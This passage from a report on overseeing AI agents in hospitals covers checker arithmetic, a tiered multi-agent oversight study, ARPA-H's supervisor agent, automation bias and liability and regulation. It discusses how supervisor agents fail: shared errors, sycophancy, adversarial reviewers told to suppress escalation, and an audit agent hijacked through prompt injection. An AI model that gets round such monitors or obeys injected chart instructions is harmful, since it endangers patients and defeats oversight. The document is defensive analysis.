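The hospital might add a second checker, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It can stop an action only when both checkers flag it, or when either does. The result also depends on whether the two checkers make independent mistakes or the same ones:

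| Setup | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker alone | 45 | 5 | 498 |
| Both must flag, independent mistakes | 40.5 | 9.5 | 50 |
| Both must flag, same mistakes | 45 | 5 | 498 |
| Either can flag, independent mistakes | 49.5 | 0.5 | 1,443 |
| Either can flag, same mistakes | 45 | 5 | 995 |

If the two checkers make mistakes independently, stopping an action only when both flag it cuts false alarms by 90%, from 498 to 50, but misses about 4.5 more harmful actions a day. Stopping it when either one does cuts the misses from five a day to one every two days, but nearly triples the false alarms.

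If the second checker repeats all of the first one's mistakes, these benefits disappear. Requiring both to flag an action before stopping it gives the same results as using the first checker alone. Letting either one stop an action catches no additional errors and doubles the false alarms, because the second checker is less specific.

Real pairs of checkers will share some mistakes but not all. A fixed rule and a supervisor agent should share fewer than two supervisor agents built on the same language model, but the rule and the agent can still both go wrong if the chart has the wrong start date. Before paying for a second checker, a hospital should run both checkers on the same set of known errors and count how many get past both.

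It can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer actions. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are hard to undo, and these include 40 of the 50 harmful ones. If the first checker reviewed only these 1,000 actions, it would raise 36 true alarms and 48 false ones, so more than two in five alarms would be real. It would stop nine fewer harmful actions than before, but staff could reverse most of those nine.

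### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, describe a system that gives more scrutiny to more difficult cases. It copies the way a nurse refers a problem to a doctor, who may then refer it to a specialist. The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Recruit.** An agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist. The system creates these experts by giving general-purpose language models different instructions.
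2. **Route.** A router assigns each expert to one of three tiers. In the experiments, tier 1 had up to three agents, tier 2 up to two and tier 3 only one.
3. **Assess.** Starting with the lowest tier, each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It gives its confidence in that rating as a number from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning and recommends for or against escalation. Agents in the same tier can also discuss the case and make a joint recommendation.
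4. **Escalate or stop.** The system applies the escalation condition below.
5. **Decide.** A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions, then gives an overall risk level, its reasons and a recommendation.

The case moves up a tier if all of these are true:

- at least one agent recommends escalation, or the tier does so jointly
- the next tier has an agent
- the next tier accepts the case, if the system is set to ask it

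This condition doesn't include the risk and confidence ratings. They may influence an agent's recommendation, but an agent could rate a case as critical without recommending escalation, and the case might then go no further. A hospital using this design could add a fixed rule that sends every case rated critical to a person.

A higher tier can also refuse a case that a lower tier tries to escalate. Tier 2 accepted 85% of the cases that tier 1 tried to escalate, and tier 3 accepted about 70% of those from tier 2. The paper describes refused cases as returning to the lower tier with feedback, but its published algorithm goes straight to the final decision.

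The system can also ask for human review, and it did so more often when the last agent's confidence in its risk rating was high than when it was low. The most confident ratings were mostly for high or critical risks, where human review makes sense. A hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to staff could therefore miss the most dangerous ones.

### What the benchmarks and ablations found

Kim and colleagues tested the system on five sets of safety questions. The table gives results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, compared with the best of ten other methods on each benchmark:

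| Benchmark | What it tests | Tiered system | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Responses to unethical medical requests, scored from 1 to 5 | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| LLM Red Teaming | Appropriate answers to realistic but risky medical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Medical Triage | Choosing the action that fits a given ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
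| MM-SafetyBench | Resisting images and text designed to produce unsafe answers | 90.3% | 89.2% |

Kim and colleagues' main claim is that the system did best on four of the five benchmarks, which matches its results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it led on all five, and with OpenAI's o3 it led on three and tied on one. Several of these leads are small, and on SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench the lead is smaller than the variation reported for each method's score. The MedSafetyBench result is also confusing, because the paper describes the score as measuring harmfulness, with lower scores being safer, but ranks higher scores as better.

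An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. These were the main findings:

- **Tiers.** The system scored over 3.2% higher than versions that put every agent in a single tier.
- **First reviewers.** Removing the tier 1 agents did the most damage, and removing the tier 3 agent did the least.
- **Model strength.** Using the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. Saving them for the highest tier worked less well.
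- **Discussion.** Letting agents talk within and between tiers raised the MedSafetyBench score from 4.81 to 4.93.
- **Bad reviewers.** When the researchers added agents with instructions to play down risks and avoid escalation, scores fell, but less than in two rival multi-agent systems.

The results on first reviewers and model strength are the most useful for a hospital, which might try to save money by using a cheap model for the first check and an expensive one for appeals. If the cheap model approves a harmful action, the expensive model never reviews it.

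The tiered system's accuracy on the triage questions rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, then fell slightly. A simple majority vote leveled off at about 63% after three or four agents. This comparison favors the tiered system because it uses the best arrangement of that system the researchers found for each number of agents.

The extra checking takes time. On test samples with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system took an average of 19 seconds per case, compared with under four for a single model. It cost about 0.13 cents per case. Checking 10,000 actions a day would cost only $13 but take about 54 hours of processing, so a hospital would need to run at least three copies at once.

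### The clinician study

Kim and colleagues also had six doctors work through 20 triage scenarios. The doctors chose their own answer to each before reading and rating the system's reasoning. The system alone got eight right (40%), below the doctors' average of 51.8%. With their feedback, it got 12 right (60%), and none of its correct answers became wrong.

That is encouraging, but the whole improvement comes from four scenarios. The doctors also matched only about half of the reference answers, so the scenarios probably leave a lot of room for disagreement. They agreed moderately well on when human review was necessary, poorly on whether the system's recommendations were appropriate, and not at all on how well it handled safety risks.

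None of these tests used live patient records. The system answered written benchmark questions, whereas a supervisor agent in a hospital would have to judge another agent's request to change a patient's chart. Kim and colleagues leave tests with EHRs to future research. They also warn that the reviewing agents may make correlated errors if they share the same underlying model, in which case a second reviewer would add little.

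### The supervisor that ARPA-H wants

ARPA-H is funding the development of two AI agents through its 39-month ADVOCATE program. One would manage patients' heart failure between visits, including by changing prescriptions, and the other would supervise it. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, expects the supervisor to be harder to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

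ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets requirements for a supervisor agent that monitors a clinical agent. The supervisor must read what patients tell the clinical agent and what the agent produces. It must estimate how urgent the case is, how accurate and certain the agent's reasoning is, and what could go wrong if the agent acts or fails to act. It then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisor must be able to stop it and switch it to a safe mode. The supervisor should also work for other diseases and other agents.

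ARPA-H wants to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians approve AI output before it affects care. Its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that "more automation is preferred" for both agents. According to *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, by the consultancy EverGlade, a later amendment made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in choosing proposals. Physicians' groups still insist that doctors play a central role in overseeing medical AI, according to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*.

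The January solicitation sets targets for the supervisor at the end of each of the first two years, including these:

| Target | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the clinical agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Recognizing good treatment recommendations | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Judging urgency and the risk of acting | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| Judging whether tasks went to the right member of staff | Over 90% | Over 97% |
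| Response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

SamSearch (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts, lists an amendment from February that revised several sections, so some targets may have changed.

The January targets don't limit false alarms, and a supervisor agent can have high accuracy without catching any errors. The same document requires the clinical agent's serious error rate to be under 3% by the end of the second year. If the agent makes serious errors in 2% of cases, a supervisor that approves everything will be right in the other 98%. A hospital buying such a system should therefore ask for the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity separately.

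ARPA-H has tried to keep the supervisor independent of the agent it monitors. Teams had to submit technically separate proposals for the two, and the health systems that test the agents can't build either one. The solicitation says that separate development should reduce "AI sycophancy", in which the supervisor simply agrees with the clinical agent. But the clinical agent and its supervisor will both use records from the same health systems. They could also share a foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which developers build an agent, because ARPA-H won't pay anyone to build a new one.

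### The September awards

In September 2026, ARPA-H awarded contracts to six teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each develop a clinical agent, while Stanford University will build the supervisor agent. Duke University will test the agents on Epic and Oracle records at five health systems and at rural sites. Kaiser Permanente will use them in Epic across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics, running them silently and in randomized trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

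The program plans to drop weaker teams over time, but only Stanford is building a supervisor. The evaluators will therefore be able to compare Stanford's supervisor with the targets, but not with another team's.

Stanford plans a pipeline with three stages, each of which uses more computing power than the one before:

1. Outlier filtering.
2. Screening with rules.
3. An auditing agent that researches the case in depth.

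The pipeline is meant to give a reason for its verdict on each claim, which staff can inspect. ARPA-H's announcement doesn't explain how a case moves from one stage to the next, but the method will strongly affect which errors the pipeline catches. If only unusual cases go past the first stage, the auditing agent will never review an error that looks ordinary, like the 10 mg dose of apixaban. If each stage independently catches 90% of the harmful actions that reach it, and an action must be flagged at all three stages to be stopped, the pipeline would stop only 0.9³, or about 73%, of harmful actions.

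The alternative is to send more cases to the auditing agent, but this may conflict with the one-second target. The tiered system took about 19 seconds per case without researching anything. Stanford might have the auditing agent review cases afterward, or check a random sample of the cases that the first two stages passed. A sample would at least show what those stages were missing.

### Leaving clinical decisions to a rule engine

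Another approach is to keep the language model from making clinical decisions. In an award announcement, Atman Health (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the records and talks to patients, while a separate rule engine makes every clinical decision. The engine has more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat, and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. Before proposing a drug, the engine checks for reasons the patient shouldn't take it, and it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation.

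Atman argues that doctors and regulators can't let software act alone if they can't examine its reasoning. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, said a doctor must be able to ask what the system checked and whether it "got the same answer every time". Bellibatlu and colleagues found that language models can give inconsistent answers.

A rule engine fixes this only in the steps it performs. The language model still reads the record and supplies the facts, so it can misread a note and give the engine the wrong start date for a drug. The engine will then consistently apply the right rule to the wrong date. A supervisor for this kind of system should probably mainly compare the facts the model extracted with the original notes.

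The numbers of criteria and schedules come from the company and don't measure how well those criteria and schedules work. Atman plans a silent trial at one center before it applies for authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Somebody will also have to keep thousands of rules up to date as treatment guidelines change.

Updoc similarly uses a rule system built by clinicians to check every action its conversational agent proposes against approved protocols before the action takes effect. So at least two of the three clinical agents in ADVOCATE will have fixed rules between the language model and the patient, in addition to Stanford's supervisor.

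### Who checks the checker

A supervisor agent can fail like any other agent, and it often has more power than the agents it watches. One example is the security audit agent that Maiti describes, which checks the computers that run his company's nine agents but doesn't judge anything clinical. It looks for exposed credentials and unsafe file permissions, compares settings across the machines and confirms that each agent has the current rules about untrusted text.

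Its scan of March 11, 2026, reported four high-severity problems. One was the startup file with 12 credentials. The others were:

- a configuration file full of credentials, on the same machine, that any user of that machine could read
- the same kind of readable file on a second machine
- a key for the language model service in a startup file on a third machine

The audit agent found nothing above low severity on the other six machines. These results show that an automated audit can find real mistakes quickly. However, they come from Maiti's own company, and the result for the six machines is right only if the agent missed nothing.

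To do this work, the audit agent can log in to all nine machines and fix the problems it finds. It can also change some audit log settings. Maiti calls it the most valuable target in the fleet. Anyone who took control of it, for example through prompt injection, could reach every other agent.

The company limits this danger mainly by restricting the agent's account to managing the fleet and by recording the agent's actions in a log that the cloud provider keeps and the agent can't change or delete. The log protects the evidence but doesn't prevent an attack. Logs of this type normally record changes to the cloud platform, not each command that somebody runs after logging in to a machine. A hospital that copied the design would need a second log for those commands, which the agent also couldn't change or delete.

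As an alternative for future work, Maiti suggests looking for exposed credentials with a scanner that has no language model and so wouldn't follow instructions hidden in a file. Another alternative is for the company to give scanning and repair to separate systems with separate permissions, so that an attacker who took over the scanner couldn't change anything.

ARPA-H wants its supervisory agent to be able to take direct control of the clinical agent and change its settings. An attacker who controlled the supervisor could affect the care of every patient the clinical agent looks after. It would be safer to let the supervisor pause the clinical agent without approval but require a person to approve any other change. A wrongful pause can still harm patients who depend on the agent, so staff need a plan for taking over its work.

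A hospital can also use planted errors to test a supervisor, by mixing them with ordinary requests in a test copy of the record system. If it plants 100 errors and the supervisor stops 90, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, plus or minus about six percentage points. The share of ordinary requests that the supervisor stops gives the false-alarm rate. The planted errors should include some that have already fooled the hospital's other agents, and a few charts with hidden instructions to approve the order.

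## Human approval and legal responsibility

When the policy gate can't decide on a request, it passes it to a human reviewer. The reviewer may have two minutes to spare and forty other requests waiting, and will often be held responsible for the result. A hospital therefore has to decide which actions need human approval, and at what point.

### Four forms of approval

People can control an agent's actions in four ways:

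- approval before each action: nothing happens until a person accepts it
- veto within a time limit: the action takes effect after a delay unless a person stops it
- review of samples afterwards: the agent acts alone, and a person later checks some of its work
- escalation by exception: the agent handles routine cases alone, and a rule or another checker sends the rest to a person

Approval requirements and vetoes differ most when nobody is paying attention, because an action that needs approval will not happen, while one that staff can only veto will go ahead. A veto therefore suits actions that staff can still reverse, and it needs a named person on duty who can use it.

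In the discharge example, a hospital might assign the actions like this:

| Action | Form of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File the discharge summary | Approval before | The family doctor and the other agents will rely on it |
| Activate the apixaban prescription and stop ibuprofen | Approval before | A wrong dose can cause bleeding, and nobody can take back a swallowed tablet |
| Ask the insurer to cover apixaban | Escalation by exception | The request is routine, but the hospital can't recall data it has sent |
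| Mark the bed as free | Veto within 15 minutes | The ward nurse can correct a mistake until the next patient is on the way |
| Copy the insurer's answer into the record | Review of samples afterwards | An error does little immediate harm, and staff can correct it from the original |

The authorization agent should wait until the doctor has approved the prescription. It can then send the standard data to the insurer on its own. If the insurer asks for more data, or the drug in the request doesn't match the prescription, the policy gate sends the case to a member of staff.

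Escalation works only if its trigger detects the cases that need human review. The medication agent would have had high confidence in the wrong apixaban dose because the hospital's order and the discharge summary agreed. A hospital that relied on the agent to report low confidence would never have seen the case.

### How often reviewers miss errors

Requiring human approval before each action assumes that the reviewer will notice mistakes. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and edited the replies before "sending" them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each erroneous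 draft, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

The study was small and did not take place in real care, where doctors might be more careful or more hurried. It also had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI, so it can't show whether the drafts led to more errors than usual. In the study, 22% of the drafts were wrong. If a hospital's agent errs in only 2% of its drafts, a doctor may approve 50 good ones in a row, which probably makes the next bad one harder to spot.

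Wrong advice can also make experts do worse than they would alone. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating:

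| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. The researchers invented the suggestions, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so these rates don't apply to a working product.

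*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made a right decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support reduced accuracy to significantly below the level without AI. The review adds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. Explanations don't reliably help, and some increased trust in wrong recommendations.

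Reviewers can also fail by leaving something out. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician does nothing because the software did not prompt them. An approval screen does little about omissions. If the medication agent leaves out the kidney test, the doctor sees a list with nothing to reject.

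Automation bias may, however, be weaker in ordinary practice than in experiments designed to provoke it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied an AI system's content into their own notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the system's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. But these doctors wrote their own notes, and someone who clicks "approve" on a finished prescription has less reason to think the case through.

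The editing method also matters. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Instructing the AI took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. It would therefore be safer for a doctor to correct the dose field of a prescription herself than to ask the agent to rewrite the order.

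### What review costs

The checker in the earlier example raised 543 alerts a day. At two minutes each, staff would need about 18 hours a day to review them, including more than 16 hours on false alarms. That is about 6,600 hours a year, or between three and four full-time staff if each works 1,800 hours. Reviewing 300 alerts a day would still take ten hours.

Two minutes is also optimistic for an alert like the one about apixaban, because the reviewer has to open the chart, find the start date and read the pharmacist's note. If each review takes six minutes, the 543 alerts would take 54 hours a day.

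In the earlier example, limiting the checker to actions that are hard to undo cut the alerts to 84. Reviewing them would take under three hours, which one pharmacist could fit into a shift.

The best data on review time come from patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% received no reply, so staff had more to look at for no benefit.

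Using an AI draft to reply to a patient saves about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply, according to NYU research covered in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A doctor who uses one draft in five and spends five seconds glancing at each of the other four loses those 20 seconds again. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from a large study of a patient portal, that errors and unnecessary detail in drafts also add to the work.

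A hospital can measure some of this burden. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes a score that estimates how much text a clinician would add to or delete from a draft. If doctors change almost nothing, the drafts may be excellent, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The hospital could check by planting a few errors in a test queue and seeing whether doctors correct them.

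For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected agents to reduce routine administration but add monitoring, checking and the handling of exceptions. The participants volunteered and were largely describing what they anticipated, so a hospital can't use the interviews to estimate how many hours to plan for.

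### Fewer approvals, better placed

The argument for fewer approvals starts with the doctor's workload. If each of the four agents asks her for three approvals per discharge, and she discharges ten patients in a morning, she has 120 decisions to make on top of seeing patients. Most will be trivial, so she will learn to click through them, and the request to approve the apixaban prescription will look like the rest.

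A better arrangement would ask her once, about the medicines, and show the pharmacist's note and the start date next to the proposed dose so that she can check it easily, since people defer to software more when checking is hard. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute because here it would read something like "dose confirmed by discharge summary", which is persuasive but wrong. The screen could also ask her to enter the date on which the dose changes, which she can't do without looking at the schedule.

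Even if doctors miss two thirds of the errors, Biro and colleagues' result doesn't show that patients would be safer without doctors' approval. If the medication agent drafts 1,000 prescriptions and 20 are wrong, a doctor who catches a third of the errors still stops about seven. She may also know things that aren't in the chart, such as that the patient can't afford the drug or has decided not to take it.

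A person and a machine together don't necessarily do better than either alone, since reviewers can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

The main danger is that a hospital treats the doctor's signature as a reason to skip other checks. A fixed rule that caught 90% of the 20 wrong prescriptions would stop 18, far more than the doctor would, so the hospital needs the rule first and the doctor second. It should remove an approval step only after measuring how many errors that step catches and finding another check that catches them.

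### A calling agent with no clinician present

WellSpan Health, a nine-hospital system that mainly serves rural areas and small communities, lets an agent called ANNA talk to patients with no clinician on the call. ANNA handles more than 140,000 calls a month in several languages, according to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps*, an account of a panel at an American Hospital Association meeting. ANNA's narrow job is to contact patients who are due for care, such as a screening test, and to do safety monitoring.

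That narrowness makes the autonomy easier to defend. If ANNA reminds a patient about a mammogram she has already had, she can correct it, and the mistake doesn't affect her medication. Safety monitoring is riskier because a patient may mention chest pain on a call with no person listening. The system needs to escalate such a call to a person immediately, since a review the next day could come too late.

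WellSpan's chief operating officer, Kasey Paulus, said that "a live human" reviews all of the cases "upfront", and according to the AHA, a person reviews every interaction before the system gets more autonomy. It is unclear whether a person reviews every call today. Reviewing 140,000 calls a month at two minutes each would take about 4,700 hours, the work of about 31 full-time staff. WellSpan may review every call only when it introduces a new task, or reviewers may read short summaries. A hospital that wants to copy the arrangement should ask WellSpan which it does, because short summaries would have to be accurate. At Intermountain, a summarizing tool turned a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient".

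CommonSpirit, which runs 150 hospitals, has a stricter policy. Its chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, said a clinician will always stand between an AI tool and a patient when the tool would otherwise diagnose or act alone. The two policies may differ less than they seem to, since reminding a patient to book a test is hardly a clinical action, though it is harder to say whether safety monitoring is one.

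### Who answers for a wrong action

An agent is not a legal person, so a patient it harms can seek redress only from people and companies. Li and colleagues found accountability and liability among the leading risks in the literature on medical agents, and described the division of responsibility as unclear and contested. For now, US courts would probably apply ordinary negligence and product liability rules.

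The doctor who signed the apixaban prescription is the most obvious defendant. A court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error. The pharmacist's note was in the chart, which counts against the doctor. An agent had also put a misleading summary in the chart, which explains her mistake but may not excuse it.

The hospital can be liable in two ways. It is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, though its liability is less clear for the many US doctors who are independent contractors. It can also be negligent itself if it chose, tested or supervised the agent carelessly. If its own tests showed that the medication agent mishandles changing doses and it deployed the agent anyway, those results would become evidence. The review queue might also become evidence, because a hospital that gives one pharmacist 500 alerts a day can't easily argue that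 the pharmacist was its safeguard.

Patients may find it harder to hold the vendor responsible. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law, and a vendor will argue that a clinician was supposed to check the output. The hospital's contract with the vendor can settle which of them pays, but it doesn't bind the patient. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, makes it easier for injured people to hold vendors responsible because it expressly covers software.

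When the agents come from several vendors, each vendor can blame another for harm to a patient. The summary agent's vendor can argue that its text was only a draft, and the medication agent's vendor can argue that its agent relied on the hospital's record. Without a log that shows which agent read what, the patient may be unable to disprove either claim.

When no clinician signs, as with the bed agent or ANNA, responsibility shifts toward the hospital that let the agent act alone. This gives hospitals an incentive to require a signature even where the signer won't catch any errors. The clinicians in Mache and colleagues' interviews saw this problem, as they expected to delegate the action but remain responsible for it. It would be fairer to ask for a signature only where the hospital also gives the signer the time and information to refuse.

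### When an agent counts as a medical device

Software can be a medical device under US law, and the FDA then regulates its safety and effectiveness. But the law leaves out some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. To stay outside the device rules, a software function must meet four criteria:

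1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

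The summary agent probably meets the third criterion, because the FDA lists discharge papers among its examples. The examples also include notices that prevent duplicate prescriptions, such as those from medication reconciliation. A drafted prescription is a specific treatment output, which the FDA normally considers a failure of the third criterion. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Drafting the standard apixaban schedule might qualify once the doctor has chosen that drug for a new clot, but choosing between apixaban and another anticoagulant probably wouldn't.

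If the medication agent activated the prescription itself, it would no longer be making a recommendation, so it probably would not meet the third criterion. An agent that gives medical recommendations directly to patients also falls outside the exclusion. The law separately excludes administrative software such as billing and scheduling tools, so the bed agent and the authorization agent are probably not devices.

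The FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The 2022 guidance treated time pressure under the third criterion, and the FDA moved it to the fourth in early January 2026, as Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) explains. In the same revision, which allows more software to fall outside the device rules, the FDA dropped a discussion of how the level of automation and automation bias affect that criterion, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

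This test suits agents badly for three reasons. First, it depends on whether a professional *can* review the basis for a recommendation, and studies of automation bias suggest that many won't. Second, it assumes that the basis is sound. The medication agent could show the doctor exactly what it relied on, but she would see a summary written by another agent. Third, a small change in permissions can let an agent act instead of only advising. If a hospital changes the medication agent's access from draft writes to committed writes, the agent may become a device even though the vendor hasn't changed its code.

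The FDA is considering a framework that deals with action more directly. It published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. The paper would sort software by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. As Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes it, the scale of activity has four levels:

- information that doesn't direct the user
- information that directs the user toward an action
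- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

An AI system's risk depends on the possible consequences of its output as well as its autonomy, and the consequences can matter more. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two of the FDA's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks as high risk even though it is only information. The FDA also suggests testing whether an agent stops for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action, and asks whether supervisor agents could do some of the monitoring after a product goes on sale.

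The scale fits agents better than the four criteria do, but it doesn't distinguish careful supervision from cursory supervision. The medication agent would count as supervised whether the doctor reads the chart or clicks through 120 approvals. The scale also rates one function at a time, so it could rate each of the four discharge agents as low or moderate risk without accounting for the error that passes between them.

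None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. The comment period closed on October 19. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, supported the two scales but asked the FDA to keep software that isn't legally a device out of them. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

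Meanwhile, companies can seek clearance for narrow products. In December 2025, the FDA cleared one from Updoc, which is also developing a clinical agent for ADVOCATE. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician.

### Certified records and the Joint Commission

A second set of federal rules covers the EHR itself. Since January 2025, the federal health IT office's HTI-1 rule has required vendors of certified EHRs with decision support to disclose 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply. These include a tool's intended use, training data, known risks and results on tests for accuracy and fairness, and they work much like a model card inside the record system.

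The office proposed removing these model-card requirements in December 2025, in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. A hospital should check whether that change has taken effect before it counts on getting the information.

Even in their strongest form, the rules help only partly with agents. EHR vendors must supply the facts only for tools they provide as part of their certified software, so a hospital that buys its medication agent elsewhere may get none. The attributes also describe how a model makes predictions, but not which tools an agent can call, what it may write or which other agents read its output. A hospital needs that information to decide where to require human approval.

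The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends seven things:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, anonymous reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
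- staff training

The guidance is voluntary and isn't an accreditation standard, so a hospital can't lose its accreditation merely for ignoring it. A patient's lawyer could still use it in court to show what a careful hospital does.

Its main weakness for agents is that it deals with AI tools one at a time, so a hospital could follow it and never examine what passes between two agents. Event reports have the same weakness, since staff would probably report the apixaban error as a problem with the medication agent, where they found it.

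### The EU AI Act

European hospitals will face firmer duties, but these do not apply yet. The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions, so the medication agent could be high-risk in Europe even if US device rules do not cover it.

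The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency triage, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The start date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

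Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If it finds a serious incident, it must inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell its workers before using such a system in the workplace.

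These duties are more useful than requiring only a signature, because they require the overseer to have support and the power to intervene. A hospital that gave a pharmacist 18 hours of alerts a day would have trouble meeting them. But awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself, and the Act sets no limit on how many errors an overseer may miss.

The Act is also based on the assumption that someone can oversee each system separately. If the pharmacist stops the medication agent, its draft dose may already have gone to the insurer through the authorization agent, and the bed agent may still be waiting for a prescription. The bed agent probably isn't high-risk, in which case the Act doesn't require anyone to oversee it, even though it can rush a high-risk decision.

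A hospital (the deployer) takes on the much heavier duties of the vendor (the provider) if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Hospitals routinely edit agents' prompts and connect agents to new tools. Changing a greeting won't count as a substantial modification, but letting an agent activate prescriptions might, so a hospital should get legal advice before making that change.

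## The audit trail across agents

A court, a regulator or the hospital can divide responsibility for the wrong apixaban dose only after tracing where the dose came from. The evidence is in the audit trail, but the rules and formats for hospital audit trails mostly predate AI agents.

### What ordinary access logs record

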